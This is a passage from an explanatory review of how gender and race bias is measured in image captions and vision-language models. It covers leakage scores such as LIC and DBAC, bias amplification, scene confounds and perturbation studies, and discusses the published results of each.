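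Hall and colleagues tried adding "their" as a third option. BLIP-2, a captioning model from 2023, chose it for about 1% of the photographs. CLIP, which only scores how well a text matches an image, chose it for 17% overall and for 31% of photographs with a man and a woman, close to the third expected from random choice. "The doctor and their patient" is an unusual phrase for a single doctor, and a model may avoid it for that reason alone, so BLIP-2's result doesn't show that it nearly always names a gender in its own captions. Forced-choice tests can show which gender a model associates with a scene, but they can't replace a count of the words in captions the model writes freely.

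### Should captions name gender or race at all?

An error rate counts wrong gender words as failures, while a reveal rate measures only how often captions mention gender. Whether a high reveal rate is good depends on what captions are for, and the people who use them or appear in them disagree.

The main argument for naming gender and race is equal access. Eleven of the 25 screen-reader users whom Bennett and colleagues interviewed in 2021 often wondered what people looked like and thought that blind people should have access to whatever sighted people can see. Nineteen wanted this information when a conversation was about identity. One participant, a Black man, got into an argument online with an activist who accused him of talking to her the way men typically talk to women. He hadn't known that she was a woman. Another participant learned only later that a colleague who had complained about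 unequal pay was Black. As a woman of colour herself, the participant would have liked to talk to her about it earlier.

When a caption leaves out race or gender, readers may make assumptions about them. Some participants described themselves to audiences partly because they felt people otherwise assume everyone is white, cisgender (not transgender) and non-disabled. If they are right, a caption that omits race can mislead readers about who is in the picture.

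The argument for neutral wording is that mistakes do harm and that a photograph can show only so much. Misrepresentation had badly hurt most of the non-binary and transgender participants, but only four of the 17 people of colour. One participant had worked hard to teach others to write image descriptions and found it painful when those descriptions misgendered them. Some participants also worried about correct labels. A sighted person may notice the bracelet in a photograph before the wearer's race, but a description that always states race draws every reader's attention to it. The participants' own habits fit this concern. Of the 22 who regularly posted photographs, only three shared their race, gender and disabilities with people they knew, and they did so only occasionally. Sixteen of the other 19 said they might do so if they were writing about race, gender or disability.

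These interviews can't show how common each view is. The team recruited through activist groups and notes that its participants were probably more willing than most to discuss identity. But the interviews explain why the same person can want more information about others and also dislike a rule that puts it in every caption.

Facebook and Google had dropped gender words by 2021, but not every company had followed. According to Hanley and colleagues, Microsoft's captioning service seemed to mention gender only in some cases. Amazon's Rekognition still predicted "male" or "female" from faces in April 2021. Facebook expanded its list of concepts to 1,200 in January 2021 without announcing whether its rules on gender and race had changed.

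Facebook's caution made its image descriptions less useful. Its software described a famous photograph of President Kennedy in his car in Dallas, moments before his assassination, as "Ten people, car." The accessibility advocate Chancey Fleet called the tool "famously useless in the blind community". Much of the problem was the technology of the time, which could only list objects reliably. Today's VLMs can write rich descriptions, so leaving out gender is now purely a policy choice.

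There are options between always stating gender and never stating it. Captions could describe visible details such as hair and clothes, which nearly all of Bennett's participants preferred to identity labels from strangers. A VLM could also leave gender out of the first description and give it on request, which would address the worry about overemphasis but would not prevent errors. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' two-week trial of a GPT-4o app, answers to follow-up questions were much less accurate than the initial descriptions.

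Another option is a confidence threshold. Facebook showed a concept only if its software was at least about 80% confident, and it raised the threshold to as much as 98% for a few sensitive concepts. A company representative said that race would need much higher confidence than usual, and the project's leader argued that sometimes "no data is better than bad data". If the software's confidence is accurate, a threshold of 98% keeps the error rate among captions that name a gender at or below 2%. But a single threshold can still affect groups differently. If the software is less often confident about women than about men, for example because it learned from fewer photographs of women, it will name gender less often for women. Users would then hear about men more often than about women, even if every gender word was correct.

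## Comparing what captions say about different groups

Captions can match the references well, get people's gender right and still describe women differently from men in the same situation. One way to look for such differences is to remove the words that name the group and check whether a program can still guess the group from the rest. The best-known test of this kind is LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning), which Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) introduced in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*.

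### Guessing the group from the rest of the caption

To test for gender bias, a program replaces every gender word in the captions with a neutral mark, such as X. A classifier then trains on several thousand masked captions, each paired with the perceived gender of the person in the photograph. It then predicts the gender for captions it has not seen. The researchers used equal numbers of men and women, so always guessing "man" would be right only half the time. They trained one classifier on a model's captions and another on human captions for the same images.

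The score for each set of captions combines how often the classifier is right with how sure it is:

$$\text{LIC}_M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, s_i \qquad\qquad \text{LIC}_D = \frac{1}{N^\star}\sum_{j=1}^{N^\star} r^\star_j\, s^\star_j$$

$$\text{LIC} = \text{LIC}_M - \text{LIC}_D$$

The first formula covers the model's $N$ masked captions. For caption $i$, $r_i$ is 1 if the classifier guesses the person's labelled gender and 0 if it doesn't, and $s_i$ is its confidence in that gender. The starred symbols in the second formula mean the same for the human captions. People use a wider vocabulary than captioning models do, so the team first blanked out every word in the human captions that the model never used.

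Here are four invented captions for two photographs, one of a woman in a kitchen and one of a man with a skateboard.

| Photograph | Writer | Masked caption | Guess and confidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Person | "X makes lunch for some friends" | Man, 0.55 | 0 |
| Man | Person | "X sits on a bench with a skateboard" | Man, 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Woman | Model | "X cooks in a kitchen" | Woman, 0.80 | 0.80 |
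| Man | Model | "X holds a skateboard" | Man, 0.70 | 0.70 |

The human captions average 0.35 and the model's average 0.75, so LIC is 0.40, which is usually multiplied by 100 and reported as 40. Real LIC scores are much lower. With two groups, a classifier that had learned nothing would be 50% confident and right half the time, so the chance level for $\text{LIC}_M$ and $\text{LIC}_D$ is 25.

All four captions can be true. "X cooks in a kitchen" is a clue that X is a woman only because more of the kitchen photographs show women, and the model might have written the same sentence about a man in that kitchen. A positive LIC therefore means that the model's captions contain more clues to gender than human captions of the same pictures, even if all the captions are true.

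Comparing captions of the same pictures removes some of the influence of the scene, but the captions can still differ in what they mention. If the human captions describe the lunch and the model's captions describe the kitchen, the model scores higher even though its captions are accurate. Captioning models also tend to describe similar scenes in the same words, which probably makes their captions easier for a classifier to learn from than sentences by hundreds of different people. In the 2022 results, models with smaller vocabularies tended to have higher scores, but the link was weak ($R^2$ of 0.15).

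### Nine captioners on COCO

Hirota and colleagues tested nine captioners on COCO-gender. The table shows LIC scores for five of them, using two versions of the classifier. One version was trained only on the captions, while the other started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text.

| Captioner | Gender error rate | LIC, trained from scratch | LIC, with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
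| NIC (Show and Tell) | 14.3% | 3.7 | −0.8 |
| Att2in | 4.1% | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Oscar | 1.4% | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| NIC+ (NIC with extra training) | 12.9% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| NIC+ with Equalizer | 7.7% | 11.8 | 7.3 |

Burns and colleagues designed Equalizer to make a captioner base its choice of gender word on the person in the picture. It reduced gender errors but had the highest LIC of the nine captioners, which a developer tracking only the gender error rate would have missed. Hirota and colleagues suggest that after Equalizer chooses a gender, it adds other words associated with that gender, even if the picture doesn't support them.

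LIC scores also depend on the classifier. With BERT, the human captions became easier to classify too, so every LIC score fell and NIC's became negative. NIC still had the lowest score and Equalizer the highest, so the top and bottom ranks are more reliable than the sign of a small score.

For skin tone, the nine LIC scores ranged from 4.5 to 8.6. The human captions scored about 27, barely above chance, and the models' captions averaged 33.7. But the team had only 1,972 images to train the classifier and 220 to test it, and the models' scores typically varied by about 2 points when the team retrained it from a different random start.

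The team also erased parts of the photographs to find where the clues came from. Oscar's captions scored 48.5 on the original images, 46.2 without the object most closely tied to gender, 39.7 without the person and 39.0 without either. Because 39.0 is far above 25, they conclude that the captioner's language component produces much of the bias. The rest of the scene is another possible source, since a kitchen is still recognizable after the cook and the oven are erased.

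### Age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity on PHASE

Garcia and colleagues ran the same test on PHASE with OFA and ClipCap, two captioners trained on Google Conceptual Captions. They describe $\text{LIC}_M$ as accuracy without the confidence weighting, so chance is 50 for two groups and the scores can't be compared with those from 2022. The margins are the standard deviation over ten training runs of the classifier.

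| Attribute | Chance | OFA: accuracy | OFA: LIC | ClipCap: accuracy | ClipCap: LIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4 groups) | 25.0 | 61.1 ± 3.7 | 7.9 | 57.4 ± 3.7 | 6.2 |
| Gender | 50.0 | 74.7 ± 3.7 | 2.0 | 76.7 ± 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Skin tone, lighter or darker | 50.0 | 60.6 ± 4.9 | −2.4 | 68.0 ± 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Ethnicity (7 groups) | 14.3 | 22.6 ± 5.4 | 0.9 | 24.8 ± 7.5 | 2.9 |

Most of the clues to gender and age were already in the human captions. The classifier guessed gender correctly for 72.7% of the human captions (its accuracy on OFA's captions minus OFA's LIC), and its accuracy was only 2 points higher on OFA's captions. For age, its accuracy was 53.2% on the human captions, about twice the chance level, and 7.9 points higher on OFA's.

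Amplification was largest for age, although skin tone tied with it for ClipCap. Age is also the attribute for which it is easiest to imagine truthful clues, such as a playground or a school uniform. The list of masked age words includes "baby", "child" and "elderly" but not "old", "boy" or "girl". Unless the team also masked gender words in the age test, a caption such as "a boy on a swing" revealed the person's age group to the classifier. The masking of the human captions had the same gaps, so they raise LIC only if the models used the unmasked words more often than people did.

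The skin-tone results go in opposite directions for the two captioners, and neither is larger than the variation between training runs. The ethnicity scores are too noisy to interpret because each group had only 64 samples. OFA's gender result (2.0) is also smaller than its variation between runs (3.7), while ClipCap's (2.7) is somewhat larger than its variation (1.8).

### Bias amplification and the objections to it

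LIC is one of several measures of bias amplification, the tendency of a model to strengthen associations in its training data. The invented snowboard captioner, which turned 70% "man" in the training captions into 100%, is an extreme case. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, made the idea popular. (This is a different Zhao from the one whose team labelled COCO-gender.) They studied programs that label activities and objects in photographs and don't write sentences. For an activity or object $o$ and a gender $g$, they counted how often the two occur together, $c(o, g)$, and calculated

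$$b(o, g) = \frac{c(o, g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o, g')}$$

Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training data and 84% in the program's predictions, so the amplification was 0.17. The average amplification across all the associations that counted as biased was 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects.

The main objection is that this treats the training data as the standard. A program that matched the data by predicting a woman in exactly 67% of cooking scenes would score zero. As *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) points out, a score of zero means only that the model hasn't added to the bias in the dataset, not that its predictions are unbiased. Similarly, if people write about women's clothes and men's jobs, a captioner that does the same scores zero on LIC.

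Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, acknowledge this limitation but see an advantage in it. A model that makes no mistakes amplifies nothing, so reducing amplification never requires a wrong label, whereas a model might have to mislabel some images to split every activity equally between men and women. Amplification is therefore useful for measuring the bias that training added, but $\text{LIC}_M$ is worth publishing alongside LIC to help judge whether the captions themselves are acceptable.

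Their main complaints about the 2017 score are technical. The score doesn't account for the fact that men make up 71% of the people in COCO. It counts ovens as a male object because men appear in 56% of the photographs with an oven. But 56% is lower than men's overall share, so ovens are actually associated with women. When the program then tied ovens even more closely to women, the score showed a reduction in bias.

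In captions too, a nearly even gender split for one object can hide a bias if men are mentioned more often overall. In *Women Wearing Lipstick*, Sabir and Padró (2023) counted gender words in captions by seven models, the newest of which was BLIP-2. Men made up 47% to 58% of gender mentions in captions that mentioned a kitchen, compared with 66% to 69% across all objects, so kitchens leaned towards women. Skateboards leaned heavily towards men, at 89% to 97%.

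A single number also doesn't show which way the association runs. Men's share of photographs with a keyboard rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. A program could produce this increase by predicting keyboards too often in photographs of men or by predicting men too often in photographs with keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that the program labelled too many of the people at keyboards as men, but missed keyboards in photographs of men.

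The model also predicted "man" too often, for 75.6% of images when the true share was 71.2%. Adjusting the cut-off to match the true share reduced the overall amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. The remedy Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2017 reduced it only to 0.021. Much of what looked like many separate stereotypes therefore came from the model predicting "man" too often overall.

### Directional scores for captions

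LIC has the same blind spot. If a model writes "a woman is holding a knife" too often, LIC can't show whether it sees knives near women or women near knives. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, proposed a directional version called DBAC. For the direction from gender to objects, they mask the gender words and train a classifier to guess the gender, as in LIC. They then multiply its accuracy $Q$ by how often the captions mention the object and divide by how common the gender is:

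$$\omega = Q \cdot \frac{P(\text{object})}{P(\text{gender})} \qquad\qquad \text{DBAC} = \frac{\omega_{\text{model}} - \omega_{\text{human}}}{\omega_{\text{model}} + \omega_{\text{human}}}$$

For the opposite direction, the classifier guesses the object from a caption in which the object words are masked but the gender word is still visible. Scores are multiplied by 100, so they run from −100 to 100, and a negative score means less bias than in the human captions.

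All 13 captioners scored below zero in the direction from gender to objects. Eight scored above zero in the direction from objects to gender, with NIC highest at 27. LLaVA, BakLLaVA and Florence scored below zero in both directions, but they had not learned from COCO's captions, so their scores show a difference from those captions rather than amplification.

The negative scores from gender to objects don't necessarily mean that the captions are less biased. LLaVA scored −76, so its $\omega$ was only about a seventh of the human one. Lower accuracy can explain only part of that difference. With two genders, even a poor classifier should be right about half the time, so $Q$ can fall by little more than half. By the published formula, the rest must come from how often the captions mention the objects. A captioner could therefore lower its score by naming fewer objects or using different words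 for them.

Nair and colleagues tested DBAC in the direction from objects to gender by covering more and more of the people in the photographs, which forced the captioner BLIP to rely on the surroundings. DBAC rose steadily from 10 to 33, as expected, while LIC went from 11 to 9, back to 11, and then to almost zero. DBAC also varied 60% to 85% less than LIC, on average, when the team changed the part of the classifier that processes the sentence.

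They also found that LIC makes models look more biased by blanking rare words. If a model never writes "tire" or "diaper", then "X changing a tire" and "X changing a diaper" become the same sentence, and the human captions lose a clue to gender. Replacing such words with the nearest word the model does use raised the human captions' gender score from 66.9 to about 70 or 71. LIC subtracts that score from the model's, so if the model's score stays the same, LIC falls by 3 to 4 points, which is more than the gender amplification measured on PHASE.

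### Longer captions

Early captioning models wrote about ten words per image, which left little room for content to differ between groups. Developers now often train models on longer captions that a language model wrote or expanded. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compared three sets of these longer captions with COCO's human captions for the same images. GPT-4 with vision wrote one set, ShareGPT4V, from scratch. ChatGPT produced the other two by merging existing captions with the output of other vision models.

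| Captions | Average length in words | Objects in the image that captions mention | Gender error rate | LIC | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (human) | 11.3 | 42.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 44.6% | 1.4% | 1.2 | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 59.4% | 3.2% | 14.3 | 9.2% | 4.0% |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 61.7% | 2.5% | 17.4 | 20.7% | 5.7% |

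The zeros for COCO are the baseline, not a finding. An invented object is one that a caption names but that isn't in the picture, counting only COCO's 80 object categories.

Richer captions did contain more clues to gender and more invented detail. The team reports an $R^2$ of 0.99 between LIC and the share of objects mentioned, but calculated it from four sets of captions, one of them fixed at zero. Longer captions also give a classifier more information, including true details about clothes and hair. Length also partly explains the invented objects. Over a fifth of the ShareGPT4V captions included at least one invented object, but the captions are so long that only 5.7% of all the objects they named were invented.

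The team also measured a difference that is harder to explain by caption length alone. For each kind of object, they compared how often captions mentioned it in photographs of men and in photographs of women, counting only photographs that contained the object. The average difference was 7.0 percentage points for the human captions and 24.9 for ShareGPT4V. The differences don't always follow the obvious stereotype. ShareGPT4V's captions mentioned handbags much more often for men, perhaps because a handbag seemed more worth mentioning when a man had it.

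Hirota and colleagues then trained BLIP on each set and had it caption new images. They calculated that training increased gender bias by an average of 30.9% and invention by 59.5%, but the results differed between datasets. With FuseCap, LIC rose from 14.3 in the training captions to 17.3 in BLIP's own, while with ShareGPT4V it fell from 17.4 to 14.3. BLIP's gender error rate was almost the same after training on ShareGPT4V (3.4%) and on COCO's short captions (3.1%). Long training captions thus affected what else BLIP wrote about people much more than whether it got their gender right.

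### Which words differ

A classifier's score doesn't show which words reveal a person's group. *VISBIAS* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) looked for those words. The team collected 700 photographs from Google Images of people in seven occupations and five racial groups, with ten photographs for each combination of occupation, gender and racial group. Five VLMs and the image generator Midjourney, which can also describe pictures, each wrote 16 descriptions per photograph. The team then listed the words that were significantly more common for one group than for a comparison group.

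The lists include "makeup", "blouse" and "hijab" for women, and "tie", "suit" and "beard" for men. Most of these words name something visible. The occupation words are better evidence of bias, because the set has as many male nurses as female ones. "Doctor" was typical of men in captions from Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaVA-1.6, and "nurse" or "nurses" was typical of women in captions from LLaVA-1.6 and Midjourney. Even so, the photographs may differ within an occupation. For example, more of the male nurses may wear a doctor's white coat.

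The lists by race depend heavily on which photographs were used. GPT-4V's words for Asian people include "desk", "laptop", "dessert" and "statue", and its words for Hispanic people include "bakery" and "bridge". Gemini's lists include "embiid" for Black people and "nowitzki" for white people, the surnames of two basketball players. Because each photograph has 16 descriptions, one or two photographs can be enough to put a word on the list.

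Huang and colleagues also scored how positive the wording was, and concluded that Gemini and Midjourney show the strongest biases, mostly against Middle Eastern and Black people. Their sentiment scores support only part of this, because all five VLMs used the most positive wording for Black people. The differences were small, however. GPT-4o's wording scored 23.0 for Black people and 21.4 for Middle Eastern people, its lowest-scoring group. GPT-4o's wording was also more positive for men than for women, while GPT-4V's was more positive for women.

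They also counted stereotypical words. When describing women, Gemini used 17.4 words per thousand from a list of stereotypes about women, and GPT-4o used 11.7. But the team did not report how often the same words appeared in descriptions of men, so these counts can't show that the models treated the groups differently.

The word lists do show a change in how models mention race. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found no racial terms in the captions of five of their six captioners. The sixth, Transformer, used a racial term in 2 captions and a cultural one, such as "mexican", in 12. For 10 of these 14 images, no human caption had such a term, and some of the model's guesses were plainly wrong. Rarity in the training captions doesn't fully explain why the other models didn't use these words. AoANet, for example, used "soaked" six times but never used "Japanese", although the two words are about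 equally rare in those captions.

By 2025, "asian" was among the typical words for Asian people in descriptions by GPT-4V, Gemini and Llama 3.2, and several lists of typical words for Black people included "black" or "african american". "White" was far less common for white people. COCO's human caption writers also named race mainly when a person wasn't white. A missing racial term therefore gives a blind reader a clue, though an unreliable one, that the person is white.

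### Faces without a scene

Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* that description tasks can't compare groups fairly, because objects and backgrounds also differ between groups. Asking directly about a person's job or character doesn't work well either, since many recent models refuse to answer. They therefore gave 20 models a FairFace portrait, told them it showed the user, and asked for a story about an imaginary person. The face is irrelevant to the task, so the character's job and personality shouldn't depend on it.

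The stories differed between groups in all 20 models. Mechanics were more common in stories for men and nurses in stories for women. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100, the gender score was 14.5 for GPT-5 and between 21 and 48 for the open models. The race scores ranged from 16.8 for GPT-5 to 27.8 for one version of InternVL3.5. With 500 stories per group, chance alone would produce a score somewhat above zero, so comparing models is more informative than looking at each score on its own.

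The three versions of InternVL3.5 had gender scores of 28 to 48. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, a model from the same family showed almost no difference in caption quality between men and women. These results are compatible because a model can describe everyone equally well and still draw on stereotypes when it invents details. The gender scores come from stories, which require much more invention than captions, so they probably overstate the stereotyping a user would notice in an ordinary image description.

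## Separating the effect of the person from the effect of the scene

Most photographs that people want captioned show a person with objects and a background. If women and men appear in different surroundings, those surroundings alone may explain why their captions differ.

Perceived gender can affect a model's output directly or through the scene. The direct effect covers everything the model does differently because the person looks like a woman or a man. The indirect effect arises because a dataset shows women and men in different places, and the model describes some places better than others or in different words. A raw gap between groups mixes the two effects.

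For caption scores, a short formula separates them. Let $s_w(b)$ and $s_m(b)$ be the average scores of captions for women and men in scenes of type $b$, and let $p_w(b)$ and $p_m(b)$ be the shares of women's and men's photographs with such a scene. The gap, women minus men, is then

$$\text{gap} = \sum_b p_m(b)\,\bigl[s_w(b) - s_m(b)\bigr] \;+\; \sum_b \bigl[p_w(b) - p_m(b)\bigr]\,s_w(b)$$

The first sum compares women with men in the same kind of scene. The second comes only from differences in the mix of scenes. Suppose a model averages a CIDEr of 120 in kitchens and 100 on ski slopes, for women and men alike. If 60% of the women and 40% of the men are in kitchens, the women average 112 and the men 108, a gap of 4 points that comes entirely from the second sum. The second sum can also outweigh the first and reverse the gap, which is one reason datasets disagree.

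The arrow from gender to scene may reflect which pictures people upload or how researchers searched for them, rather than an effect of gender on where people are. Statisticians call the scene a confounder if something else, such as the way a collection was assembled, ties it to gender. They call it a mediator if gender itself influences where people are photographed. In both cases, comparing people in similar scenes isolates the direct path. Whether the scene is a confounder or a mediator matters when deciding whether to remove its contribution at all.

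"Direct" and "indirect" effects have another meaning in research on the internal workings of models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, split the effect of gender into a part that runs through a particular layer of the model and a part that bypasses it. They varied gender in the question, by asking whether the photo showed a male or a female worker, but didn't change the photo, so their results can't separate the effect of the person from the effect of the scene.

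### How much the scene gives away

To find out how closely scenes and gender are linked, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, reduced each photograph to one kind of feature and trained a classifier to predict the person's gender from it. For colour, they shrank the picture to 8 by 8 pixels. For lighting, they also averaged the hue, saturation and brightness of each of those patches. For objects, they kept only the list of objects a detector found. For the background, they blacked out the person. They used equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right half the time.

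| Dataset | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| FACET | 57.0% | 49.9% | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| MIAP | 57.5% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| PHASE | 68.0% | 60.1% | 81.3% | 66.3% |

Objects reveal the most in all four datasets, and PHASE has the strongest links for every feature. Even lighting predicts gender there.

The object figures probably overstate the role of the scene, because the detector also lists clothes. One example list in the paper includes "skirt" and "shoe" alongside "tennis racket" and "tennis ball". Observers judge gender partly from clothes such as skirts, so a classifier given "skirt" needs little information from the scene. The background figures avoid most of this problem, but the blacked-out area still shows the person's size and position in the frame. Learning from pixels may also be harder than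 learning from a ready-made list of objects. For COCO-gender, the scene without the clothes probably predicts gender with between 61% and 76% accuracy.

Clothing complicates any attempt to separate the person from the scene. If researchers hold it constant, they remove one of the cues people use to perceive gender, but if they let it vary, they count a model's response to suits as a response to men.

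### Changing the scene and leaving the person

Hirota and colleagues then tested whether these features affect bias scores. They altered one feature at a time, at three strengths, and measured each model's bias before and after:

- Colour: a random shift in hue of up to 10, 20 or 30 units on a scale of 0 to 255.
- Lighting: a random shift in brightness of the same size.
- Objects: black patches over 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects, never over the whole person.
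- Background: a blur with a radius of 10, 25 or 40 around a sharp person.

The models did not write captions. They answered 81 multiple-choice questions about each person with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Twenty questions were about personality ("friendly", "honest"), 21 about skills such as working independently, and 40 about whether the person would suit an occupation. The measure of bias is the difference in how often the model says yes:

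$$\text{YGap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{men}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{women})$$

If $M$ is the YGap on the original photographs and $M'$ the YGap on the altered ones, the relative change is

$$\Delta = 100 \times \left|\frac{M - M'}{M}\right|$$

The table shows results for the weakest versions of the two most powerful changes. The percentages come from the main paper, and the gaps, given here in percentage points, come from *Supplementary Material for Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*.

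| Model and dataset | Original gap | Gap with 10% of objects masked | Change | Gap with weak background blur | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | −1.13 | −1.48 | 31.1% | −3.01 | 165.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl3, COCO-gender | −0.92 | −1.19 | 29.5% | −2.53 | 175.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, FACET | −1.70 | −1.52 | 11.0% | −1.57 | 7.8% |
| Qwen2-VL, FACET | 0.65 | 0.92 | 41.0% | 1.32 | 103.7% |
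| InternVL-2.5, MIAP | 0.83 | 0.42 | 48.9% | 0.63 | 23.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, PHASE | 3.82 | 3.88 | 1.6% | 4.92 | 28.9% |
| EAGLE, PHASE | 3.03 | 2.55 | 16.0% | 2.46 | 19.0% |

Colour had less effect, changing scores by at most 26%, and lighting changed every score by less than 10%. Hirota and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations are unreliable because they measure responses to scene features instead of gender bias.

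The study excluded every case in which the original gap was below half a percentage point, since dividing by such a small number produces meaningless percentages. It used simple image processing because generative editing tools might add their own stereotypes. People who looked at 200 strongly altered photographs still gave the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time. Lighting served as a comparison because it has little connection with gender in three of the four datasets and so shouldn't affect the gap much.

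### How far the perturbation results go

The percentages are still large partly because the gaps are small. LLaVA-OneVision's 165.8% is a change of 1.9 percentage points. For Qwen2-VL, a change of 0.67 points on FACET is 104%, while a larger change of 1.10 points on PHASE is 29%. The cut-off of half a point removes only the most extreme cases.

The gaps may be small because the measure adds up the answers to different questions, so opposite differences can cancel out. A model that says yes more often for men when asked about carpenters, and more often for women when asked about nurses, can have a YGap near zero. Blurring the background might shift the YGap by a point or two without changing either tendency much. The personality questions include both flattering and unflattering traits, so a positive YGap doesn't necessarily mean that the model favours men.

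Blurring the backgrounds almost tripled LLaVA-OneVision's gap on COCO-gender. This also complicates the argument, because blurring should have shrunk the gap if the backgrounds had been producing it. The backgrounds may have been hiding part of the model's response to the people, or blurring may make a model rely more on the person.

Across the 19 combinations of model and dataset that passed the cut-off, weak blurring widened the gap in 11 and narrowed it in 8. Masking 10% of the objects narrowed it in 13, which fits better with the idea that objects contribute to the gap. However, a black patch over a skirt or a tie also removes evidence about the person. No change of any kind or strength reversed the direction of the gap in any combination.

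It is also unclear whether the changes removed the link between gender and scene. Earlier research found that photographs of women tend to have warmer colours, and a random hue shift centred on zero and applied to everyone leaves those photographs warmer on average. The paper's mathematical argument assumes that a change preserves the overall mix of scenes, but blurring removes sharp backgrounds altogether, so the gap could change even if gender and background were unrelated. A better test would swap backgrounds at random between photographs of women and men, although the cut-out figures would look odd.

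The lighting comparison is weaker than it seems, because a brightness shift of 10 units is about 4% of the scale and far less noticeable than a blurred room. Colour is a fairer comparison for lighting, since the team shifted both by the same number of units. At full strength on COCO-gender, the average change was 8.5% for colour and 6.4% for lighting, a modest difference given that colour is more closely linked to gender.

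The experiment does show that answers about character and ability depend on things unrelated to either. Blurring the background changed one model's answer about whether somebody could become a salesperson. The experiment also shows that rankings of models are fragile. On FACET, Qwen2-VL had the smallest gap of the five models that passed the cut-off, but two others were within 0.07 points of it. With 30% of the objects masked, Qwen2-VL had the second-largest gap.

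Dependence on the scene is not in itself a fault in a caption. A caption is supposed to mention a kitchen in the image, and it should change if the kitchen is too blurred to recognise. But the kitchen shouldn't affect an answer about whether a person is selfish, because it gives no evidence of that. The 165.8% figure therefore can't be applied to caption scores. The study didn't measure how much a gap in CIDEr or a gender error rate changes with the scene.

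Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing a sensitivity figure beside every bias score. For example, they would trust a model with a YGap of 0.05 and an average change of 10% more than one with a YGap of 0.03 and a change of 50%. They also suggest a combined score, $\text{bias} \times (1 + \alpha\Delta)$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight given to stability. If $\Delta$ is a fraction, this score ranks the two models the same way only if $\alpha$ is greater than 2. Reporting the gap before and the gap after would be easier to interpret and would also show the direction of the change.

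### Matching real photographs

A more direct remedy is to compare people in similar scenes. Zhao and colleagues did this for skin tone in 2021 with the COCO photographs they had labelled. They masked every person as Burns and colleagues had, then used a neural network to turn the rest of each image into a list of numbers. The distance between two lists measures how much the scenes differ. A stable-matching algorithm then gave each photograph of a darker-skinned person its own partner among the photographs of lighter-skinned people. In a stable matching, no two photographs from different pairs are both closer to each other than to their assigned partners. The team kept the most similar 40% of pairs, 876 images in all.

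To check the result, they trained a classifier to guess skin tone from the masked photographs. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random picture from the darker group as more likely to be "darker" than a random picture from the lighter group. Guessing gives 50%. The classifier reached 55.4% (± 4.9) before matching and 44.7% (± 9.3) after it, so it could no longer tell the groups apart. However, the groups had differed little even before matching. The clearest differences were that sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes appeared disproportionately with lighter-skinned people, and that darker-skinned people tended to be further from the centre of the picture.

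The team then compared the captions of the matched photographs in three ways. A sentiment program rated how positive the wording was, on a scale from −1 to 1. One classifier predicted skin tone from a numerical summary of each caption's meaning, and another predicted it using which of 100 common words the caption contained. Like LIC, the two classifiers test whether the group can be predicted from the captions. The sentiment column shows the score for lighter skin minus the score for darker skin, multiplied by 100, and the other columns show AUC in percent.

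| Captions by | Sentiment gap | Guessing from meaning | Guessing from words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| FC | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 55.8 ± 5.7 | 65.9 ± 4.2 |
| Att2in | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 55.3 ± 2.5 | 62.8 ± 1.5 |
| DiscCap | 0.9 ± 0.7 | 52.2 ± 2.8 | 63.0 ± 3.2 |
| Transformer | 0.6 ± 0.8 | 54.2 ± 3.1 | 66.0 ± 1.4 |
| AoANet | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 56.3 ± 3.0 | 68.0 ± 1.8 |
| Oscar | 0.6 ± 0.6 | 54.0 ± 2.6 | 64.4 ± 2.8 |

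Human-written captions were slightly more positive for lighter-skinned people than for darker-skinned people, with average scores of 0.073 and 0.059. The difference is statistically significant but tiny on a two-unit scale. None of the captioning models increased this difference, mainly because their captions were more neutral than the human ones.

Human captions also differed more in meaning between the groups than the models' captions did. The captions in this test still contained racial terms, but these are much too rare in COCO to explain an AUC of 69%. It seems that people looking at similar scenes chose to write about different things, and that the captioning models of 2021 mostly did not reproduce these differences.

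Common words in the models' captions predicted the group at least as well as those in the human captions. Zhao and colleagues think the models described similar content in different words for different groups. For example, "road" was a stronger sign of darker skin than "street" in AoANet's captions, although the pictures looked alike. They conclude that more advanced captioners are more likely to use different words for different groups, but Oscar, the best captioner of the six, scored lower than the simple FC. The margins also cover only variation between training runs. The test set has just 176 images, and the check on the masked photographs, which used the same split, had a margin of 9 points.

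The matching may also have left real differences between the scenes that the visual classifier missed. In human captions, the words that best distinguish the two groups include objects in the scene, such as "train" and "cake" for lighter skin and "pizza", "umbrella" and "clock" for darker skin. AoANet's list has "bathroom" for lighter skin and "sink" for darker skin, which looks more like chance than a pattern in how the model describes people.

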